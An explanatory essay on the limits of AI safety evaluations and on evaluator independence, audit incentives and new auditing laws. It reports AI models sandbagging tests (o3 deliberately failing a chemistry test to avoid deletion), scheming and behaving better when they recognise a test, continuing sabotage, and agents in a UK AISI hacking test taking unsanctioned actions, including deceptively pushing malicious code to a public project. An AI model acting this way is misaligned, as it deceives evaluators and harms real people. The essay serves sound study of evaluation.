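In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. A model can't pass such a task by finding a hidden answer, but expert marking is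 slow and another group of experts might disagree.

### A limit on the failure rate

To put a limit on a failure rate, an evaluator needs many runs in conditions like those the claim covers, and a reliable way of spotting failures. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

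$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but a model that fails in 0.1% of sessions would fail about 1,000 times in a million sessions. Rarer failures will usually escape a test of this size altogether:

| True failure rate | Failures in a million sessions | Chance of none in 3,000 runs | Clean runs needed to rule the rate out |
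|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.7% | 3,000,000 |

An evaluator could perhaps afford 300,000 short chats, but long agent tasks cost far more. In a cyber test that UK AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 300,000 runs about $50 million.

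The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 150 scenarios 20 times each, and the model tends to do the same thing whenever it meets the same scenario. Those 3,000 runs contain less information than 3,000 different scenarios would. Survey statisticians estimate how much less with this formula:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 286 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

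Evaluators can find rare failures in fewer runs by testing conditions they suspect cause them than by sampling at random. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its instructions conflict in a certain way. The conflict occurs in one session in 1,000, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those sessions, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who deliberately creates the conflict needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while random sampling needs about 300,000. But the evaluator has to think of the right conflict first, and must also know how often it arises in real use to estimate how many users will encounter the failure.

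An upper limit on a model's failure rate can be correct for an evaluator's test sessions but far too low for a particular customer. Suppose instructions conflict in 1% of the test sessions, and the model fails only in 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 sessions has a 22% chance of showing no failures. A company whose instructions conflict in 20% of sessions would see failures in 1% of its sessions, ten times the 0.1% limit that a test with no failures would seem to support.

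Differences like this matter in practice. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research found that the goals in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, strongly affected how often GPT-5 deceived people. OpenAI warns more generally about its own tests, in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

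Evaluators can now put useful bounds on how often fairly common failures occur under precisely described conditions. They could do this for failures about as frequent as those in Arena's index, which has error margins of a few tenths of a percentage point. They can't do it for a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions unless they already have a good idea of what triggers it.

### Showing that a model can't do something

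A model may fail at a task because the evaluator did not bring out its full ability. To claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs to try about as hard as a determined attacker would, with good tools, many attempts and a generous budget.

The result of a test depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of success at each attempt, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see only failures 82% of the time, while an attacker who makes 200 will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

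A test result also depends on the time limit. UK AISI's December test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, but its median run lasted 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which is good evidence that it couldn't do the task with the tools and budget AISI gave it, but weaker evidence about what it could do with better tools or a larger budget.

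According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said its results for the two Astra models "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' skill, but their chances against a real company could be lower than the results suggest. The simulated network had no human defenders and no cloud services, AISI had turned off some of its protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An easy target like this makes a model look more dangerous, but AISI's testing effort was also incomplete to some extent, which makes a model look less dangerous.

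A model can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong answers to fail. The evaluators could tell because they could read its reasoning, but from the answers alone they would have concluded that it was bad at chemistry.

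Evaluators can still support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it falls well short of the danger level. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the risks of automated AI research and of models spreading out of human control. Even the upper end of the interval was low enough that a moderate error would hardly have changed that conclusion. METR had much less room for error with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's possible scores extended beyond the top of the scale.

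### Changes after the test

A conclusion about one version of a model may not hold for another. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, for example, behaved quite differently from the version for download. Evaluators often test before training has finished. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, although METR did get the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab usually has good reason to think that its final version is similar to the one tested, but the evaluator has to take this on trust unless it tests the final version too.

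The safeguards around a model can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model would give a harmful answer to half of all dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 99% of those answers. Users would then get a harmful answer to 0.5% of dangerous requests. Now suppose the lab loosens the filter because it blocks too many harmless answers. If the looser filter blocks only 90% of harmful answers, the share rises to 5%. A test of the unfiltered model would give the same result before and after the change.

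UK AISI often tests models with such filters turned off, because it wants to know what a model can do if someone gets round them. The results therefore describe a different system from the one most people use. An evaluator making a safety claim needs to name the version, the safeguards and the date, and to test again when any part of the system changes. The evaluator can only retest in this way if the lab says what it has changed.

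### When a model recognises the test

All these inferences assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes that assumption doubtful. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. They placed models in artificial situations that could bring out this behaviour, and tried a training method meant to stop it. Apollo wrote that the method can "significantly reduce (but not eliminate)" the behaviour, but that the results are "complicated by models' increasing ability to recognize our evaluation environments".

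The team tested whether this recognition affected o3's behaviour by editing the reasoning that o3 wrote before it acted. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different sets of runs. In both, o3 behaved worse when its reasoning didn't mention a test. Since the researchers made the edits themselves, the results show that the recognition was a cause of the better behaviour.

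This is why the training result is hard to interpret. If a is the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a test, the measured rate of covert actions is:

$$\text{measured} = a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1 - a)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 13% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 24% of the time when it believes it is in real use. If training only raises the share of test cases in which the model believes it is being tested, from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 21.8% to 15.2%, although the model behaves no better in real use. Greater awareness alone couldn't push the measured rate below 13%, so a fall below that would need another cause. But that cause might be training that improved the model's behaviour only when it suspected a test.

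A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't rule out test awareness by looking only at runs where the model doesn't mention a test. In UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which O'Brien cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean the newer model notices fewer tests or mentions them less often.

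Models can behave worse in a test even when they recognise it as one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real coding work. The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. They mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

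The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, an evaluator can't simply assume that real behaviour is a bit worse than the score and add a safety margin.

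The effect may also be small for some models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such remarks hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that different measures of awareness mostly didn't agree. Apollo Research argues that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always affects the results. This assumption is a sensible precaution for the most advanced models, but the evidence does not show that it is true of every model.

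Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress its recognition of tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of doing this to Claude Opus 4.6, which led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". The model still misbehaved less than an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access. Its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 found no egregious misalignment, according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), but Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model.

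METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would probably have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A perfect score on a test of propensity may therefore be harder to interpret than a mediocre one, because the model could either be behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

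### What a hacking test revealed by accident

A test can also reveal behaviour that nobody designed it to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks in 122 runs, to compare the networks and measure the models' hacking skills. AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the people who ran it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

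The test's score recorded only whether an agent solved the challenge, so it would not have shown any of this. AISI found out because its general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic and its staff then reviewed the transcripts. It is now checking older evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left messages that later agents found and used, so the 95% interval of about 11% to 35% that independent runs would give doesn't apply. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, and AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

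The incident does show that the models could behave this way and would do so without being told to. One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

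Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model that recognises the test has a reason to behave well. In one set of tests by AISI, models had the chance to continue an act of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never. The tests show that Mythos Preview will sometimes continue sabotage, at least in situations like these, but they don't show that Opus 4.7 won't. AISI said that growing evaluation awareness and the limited range of behaviours tested meant that "these results should be interpreted cautiously".

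After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by October AISI had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. These precautions are sensible, but they may make elicitation less complete. An agent with less internet access has fewer tools, so a lower score might reflect the new rules rather than a weaker model.

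### Safe to deploy

To claim that a model is safe to deploy, an evaluator would need to know what the model can do, how often it misbehaves, who will use it, how well the safeguards work and how much damage a failure would cause. It would also need a standard of acceptable risk, which no test can provide.

Evaluators usually make narrower claims. Apollo Research reported that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This kind of claim is easier to support because some of the test's faults affect all the models compared. But small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the last, none might look substantially worse than its predecessor, yet the tenth would be about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first.

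A safety case is the fullest attempt to support the claim that a model is safe to deploy. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in which the developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For scheming, the developer might argue that a model could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation well and could hide its actions from people watching for them. The developer would set a threshold for each ability in advance and test whether the model falls below both. If it does, the developer can argue that the model is unable to do severe harm by scheming, even if it is inclined to.

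A model that improves enough will pass those tests, and the developer will then need a different argument, for example that its monitoring would catch any harmful action in time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some evidence for this. It describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. But METR "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies didn't report or didn't notice. METR's *Updates* reports that staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

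An argument with many steps is also weaker than each of its steps. If a safety case depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A second argument of the same strength would raise the chance that at least one holds to about 97%, but only if the two don't share a weakness. If both rely on tests that the model can recognise, a single false assumption could invalidate both.

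The main objection to safety cases is that they can make a developer's confidence look better founded than it is. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and wants to release the model. The argument can also address only the dangers the developer has thought of. Anthropic itself wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Bowkis and colleagues' warning about overconfident judgements also applies to safety cases.

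Defenders of safety cases can reply that labs have to decide whether to release a model even if nobody writes one. Without a safety case, the reasons for that decision stay in people's heads or in scattered documents. A written case lets an outsider see which claims the decision depends on and attack the weakest. Dangers that nobody has thought of remain a problem, but they would be with or without the document.

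The nearest thing to this in practice is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains why it thinks its risks are acceptable. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe that its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company examining that claim. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own AI. The range includes Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, so the review left real doubt about the claim. Without the review, readers of the risk report would have had to decide whether to trust Anthropic.

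This supports the case for written arguments, provided that somebody independent can examine the evidence. The public has to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR itself said that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had the right to review before publication, "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

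## Who pays evaluators, who gives them access, and what does the law ask them to attest?

An evaluator can run a sound test and still be unreliable if it depends on the lab it tests. The lab may pay the evaluator, decide what it can see, or influence what it publishes. Arena depends on labs for income because it sells evaluations to companies it ranks. METR doesn't charge labs for evaluations, but it needs their permission to test a model before release. Lawmakers have begun to regulate these relationships and to specify what an outside assessor must attest.

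### How payment can bias a ranking

An evaluator that ranks its own customers has a reason to be kind to them. Kindness pays when:

$$qF > dC$$

Here F is the evaluator's income from a customer, and q is how much a harsh result raises the chance of losing that customer. C is what the evaluator would lose if it were caught shading its results, and d is the chance of being caught. Suppose a lab pays $10 million a year and a harsh result makes it 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Honesty then costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If shading has a 5% chance of being caught and the evaluator would then lose $40 million, shading costs $2 million on average, which is less than honesty costs. If outside checks raised the chance of being caught to 10%, shading would cost $4 million on average, which is more than honesty costs.

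Credit ratings offer some evidence that this happens. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

At Arena, both F and C are large. Its customers pay for what they use, so a displeased lab could buy less. But labs also value the ranking because people trust it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite it when they launch models. A scandal would make those citations worthless. The weak point is d, because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes and outsiders can't recompute the whole leaderboard.

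LMArena promises to evaluate every model by the same method. This rules out the crudest favour, adding points to a customer's score, but LMArena could still choose a method that happens to suit its customers. For example, it leaves its accuracy-adjusted ranking off by default, and most of the models voters like best would lose points if it were on. There is no sign that LMArena did this to please anyone, but its commitments would not have prevented it from doing so.

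LMArena's promise of equal treatment is also hard to check when testing capacity is short, because only LMArena can see the queue. It lets developers test as many variants as it has capacity for, so when that runs out, someone has to wait. Letting paying customers go first would arguably break the promise.

Treating labs equally doesn't protect readers from practices that benefit every lab, such as testing variants privately and withholding the poor scores. Competition between evaluators might help readers, who could turn to a stricter ranking, but it would also let labs choose a lenient one. There is little such competition. Yupp, which The Next Web describes as the only other crowdsourced start-up of this kind, closed in March 2026, though Scale AI and Artificial Analysis still run their own rankings.

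### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, to which they randomly assigned half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

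Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the team picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, each of which had a 20% chance of being checked. From the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

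Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the repeat visit showed that it wasn't. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a reading far below it would have looked suspicious or been unnecessary. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less common. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties.

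Gujarat already had seemingly strict rules for auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Yet auditors and plants told the team that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had evidently not taken them.

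Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the team introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

The repeat visits probably mattered too, because they make persistent cheating risky. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a repeat, an auditor who files ten of them will have at least one checked with a probability of:

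$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The part about incentives probably applies best to AI, since evaluators who need repeat business face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors. The remedy is harder to apply. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney a fortnight later and expect a similar result, but two honest evaluators could disagree widely about the same AI model, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under different scoring rules showed. Paying evaluators to agree might therefore only teach them to copy each other.

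Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. The plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine them or shut them down, so a more truthful report about an AI model might change very little if nobody has the power to act on it.

### FrontierMath

A developer that funds a test can also get early access to it. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so that models couldn't learn the answers. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

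Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to critics on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. He said Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was also withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

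Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and a lab has legitimate reasons to pay for a difficult test, since hard problems are expensive to write and few others want to buy them. But readers in December 2024 didn't know about the arrangement, so they couldn't judge how much to trust the score. The verbal promise also gave little protection, because Epoch couldn't see what OpenAI trained on. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. It was a different model from the one OpenAI had announced and had less computing time, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the drop isn't evidence of cheating.

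### Evaluators that labs don't pay

METR is funded by donations. It has accepted free access to models and free credits for running them, but not fees for evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though METR would still struggle to do its work if labs stopped cooperating. It also doesn't fully control what it publishes, as OpenAI's right of review and Anthropic's redactions showed.

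Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so no lab or donor can cut its budget. But British law doesn't require labs to let AISI test unreleased models, and AISI answers to a government that may want AI companies to invest in Britain. METR's reports can omit what a lab won't let it publish, while AISI may give its findings to ministers and the developer without publishing them.

Neither organisation's terms are unusual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that labs mostly grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. An evaluator that turns down a lab's money but accepts these terms is only partly independent.

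### What evaluators can see

Deeper access lets an evaluator answer questions that tests alone can't settle. Earlier cases give an idea of what each kind can reveal:

| Access to | What an evaluator could discover |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | That o3 did badly on a chemistry test |
| The model's written reasoning | That o3 had failed the test on purpose |
| Model internals | How Claude behaves when researchers suppress its recognition of tests |
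| Training records | That a lab had trained a model on scenarios resembling the test |
| Staff and internal documents | That testers had doubts about a GPT-4o update before its release |

Training records are especially useful for detecting optimised scores. An evaluator with these records could check whether a lab had used the evaluator's test questions, how many variants the lab had tried, and whether it had trained only against the measured categories. Readers of FrontierMath scores needed the first of these checks. Without the records, an evaluator has to infer all this from the model's behaviour, which may reveal little if the model has learned to do well on the test.

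Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors examine how a company divides its computing power and who makes its safety decisions. They argue that an evaluator who studies only one part of a company may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. For instance, a lab could pass every test of its public products while using a riskier, unreleased model for its own research.

Labs have good reasons to resist giving auditors access to model parameters and training methods. Someone who steals the parameters can run the model without its safeguards, and the training methods are valuable trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see, although the auditor would then have to trust that system.

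### Evaluators inside the company

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In October, the funding and the extent of access were still unsettled.

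METR's review of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of what an embedded evaluator could achieve. METR could hardly have made its estimate from outside the company, but the public had to take most of the reasoning on trust. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn far more than it can make public, unless it secures the right to publish before it starts.

People who work closely with a company may also come to see things its way. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In Gujarat, better incentives made auditors more truthful, which is encouraging, but those auditors spent about a day at each plant three times a year. Someone who works beside a lab's staff for months will form closer ties, and may hope for a job there.

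Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to labs, standard contracts that stop labs from choosing auditors for their leniency, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The large labs could all pay into a common fund that assigns and pays evaluators, as in Gujarat. A lab could still refuse access, but it could no longer replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

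### Illinois: audits of compliance

Five sets of rules, two of them in California, now deal with outside assessment of advanced AI, but none requires an outside assessor to certify that a model is safe.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to make audits compulsory for advanced AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the requirement covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.

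From 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon. An outside auditor must report every year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these and related duties. The report must describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

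The developer sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. Suppose two labs find that their models can guide a beginner through 40% of the steps needed to make a weapon. One lab's framework calls for extra safeguards at 30%, the other's at 50%. Both labs can pass the audit, even though only the first adds the safeguards. Passing would show that each lab had followed its own framework, but not that either framework was good enough.

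The auditor also checks compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings the audit somewhat closer to the safety of the model. If a lab says that its model can't help with a biological weapon, the auditor may have to examine the evidence. But the ban doesn't cover statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith, so a lab that relied on a weak test could be wrong about its model and still comply.

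The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It chooses what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must justify each redaction as far as those grounds allow.

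Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Those rules stop a lab from directly rewarding a favourable report, but it can still replace the auditor the following year. The audit section doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The Act's definitions don't explain "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a firm that earns much of its income from selling a lab other evaluations could also audit that lab.

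The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed would let developers follow designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### California, the EU and the White House

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without making labs hire them. SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations". These organisations need proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them, which is closer to judging a model's safety than checking a lab's paperwork. But the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and the law doesn't specify what an organisation must conclude about a model. Each organisation must report to the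 state every year on its methods, funding and governance.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 had one set of standards for whether a system met California's legal requirements and another for whether it went substantially beyond them. The final law doesn't separate the two, so a company could advertise an assessment by a designated organisation without making clear which of the two it assessed.

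The second law, whose official summary appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of whether a company's controls meet the requirements of state law. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell these audits, and each report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. The auditor therefore attests to how it did the audit, but does not attest that the model is safe.

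AB 1405 also became less strict as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version mentions a general rule against relationships that would impair the auditor's independence, and a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ended.

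In Europe, outsiders are more involved in testing the model itself. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for the most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if, for example, the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

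The outside evaluator supplies evidence about the model's capabilities, its tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains its decision to the EU's AI Office. This arrangement fits what evaluators can establish better than asking them to certify that a model is safe, but it leaves the final judgement to the company that wants to release the model.

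The White House accord of 29 September 2026 requires the least. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Since it treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable, a company could say it had honoured the accord whether an accounting firm checked that a committee met or specialists attacked its newest model for a month.

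### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. The levels express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. It checks more for itself and examines the whole company at the higher levels, and at level 4 it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

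Level 1 is roughly the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all advanced AI. For the leading companies, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. They judge that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. If they are right, no audit available today can rule out serious deception by the company.

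The argument for a scale is that the same finding can rest on very different evidence. Suppose two auditors report that they found no sign of a lab training on a safety test, but one asked the lab's managers and the other searched the training data. A simple pass would hide this difference, so a lab would have little reason to pay for the more thorough audit. If auditors published a level instead, an insurer or government buyer could insist on the more thorough audit.

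Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion. The conclusion would lapse automatically if one of those assumptions stopped being true, for example because the lab had changed the model. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, and a model and its safeguards can change many times between audits.

A level of assurance describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the model is. A thorough audit that finds a model dangerous could carry a higher level than a superficial audit that finds nothing wrong with a harmless one. People used to car safety ratings could easily take "level 3" to mean a safer product than "level 2", so an auditor would have to state its findings alongside the level.

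The proposal's contributors also have an interest in it. They include people from METR, Apollo Research and other current or potential AI assessors, all of which could gain work from compulsory audits. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the proposal warns that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise. It recommends a body with the power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Such a body would serve part of the purpose of the repeat visits in Gujarat, provided it checked the auditors' work and not only their qualifications.

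### Certificates and legal liability

The sharpest dispute about certificates was over an early version of California's SB 813, which would have let private bodies certify AI models. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given a developer a complete defence in court if the model injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

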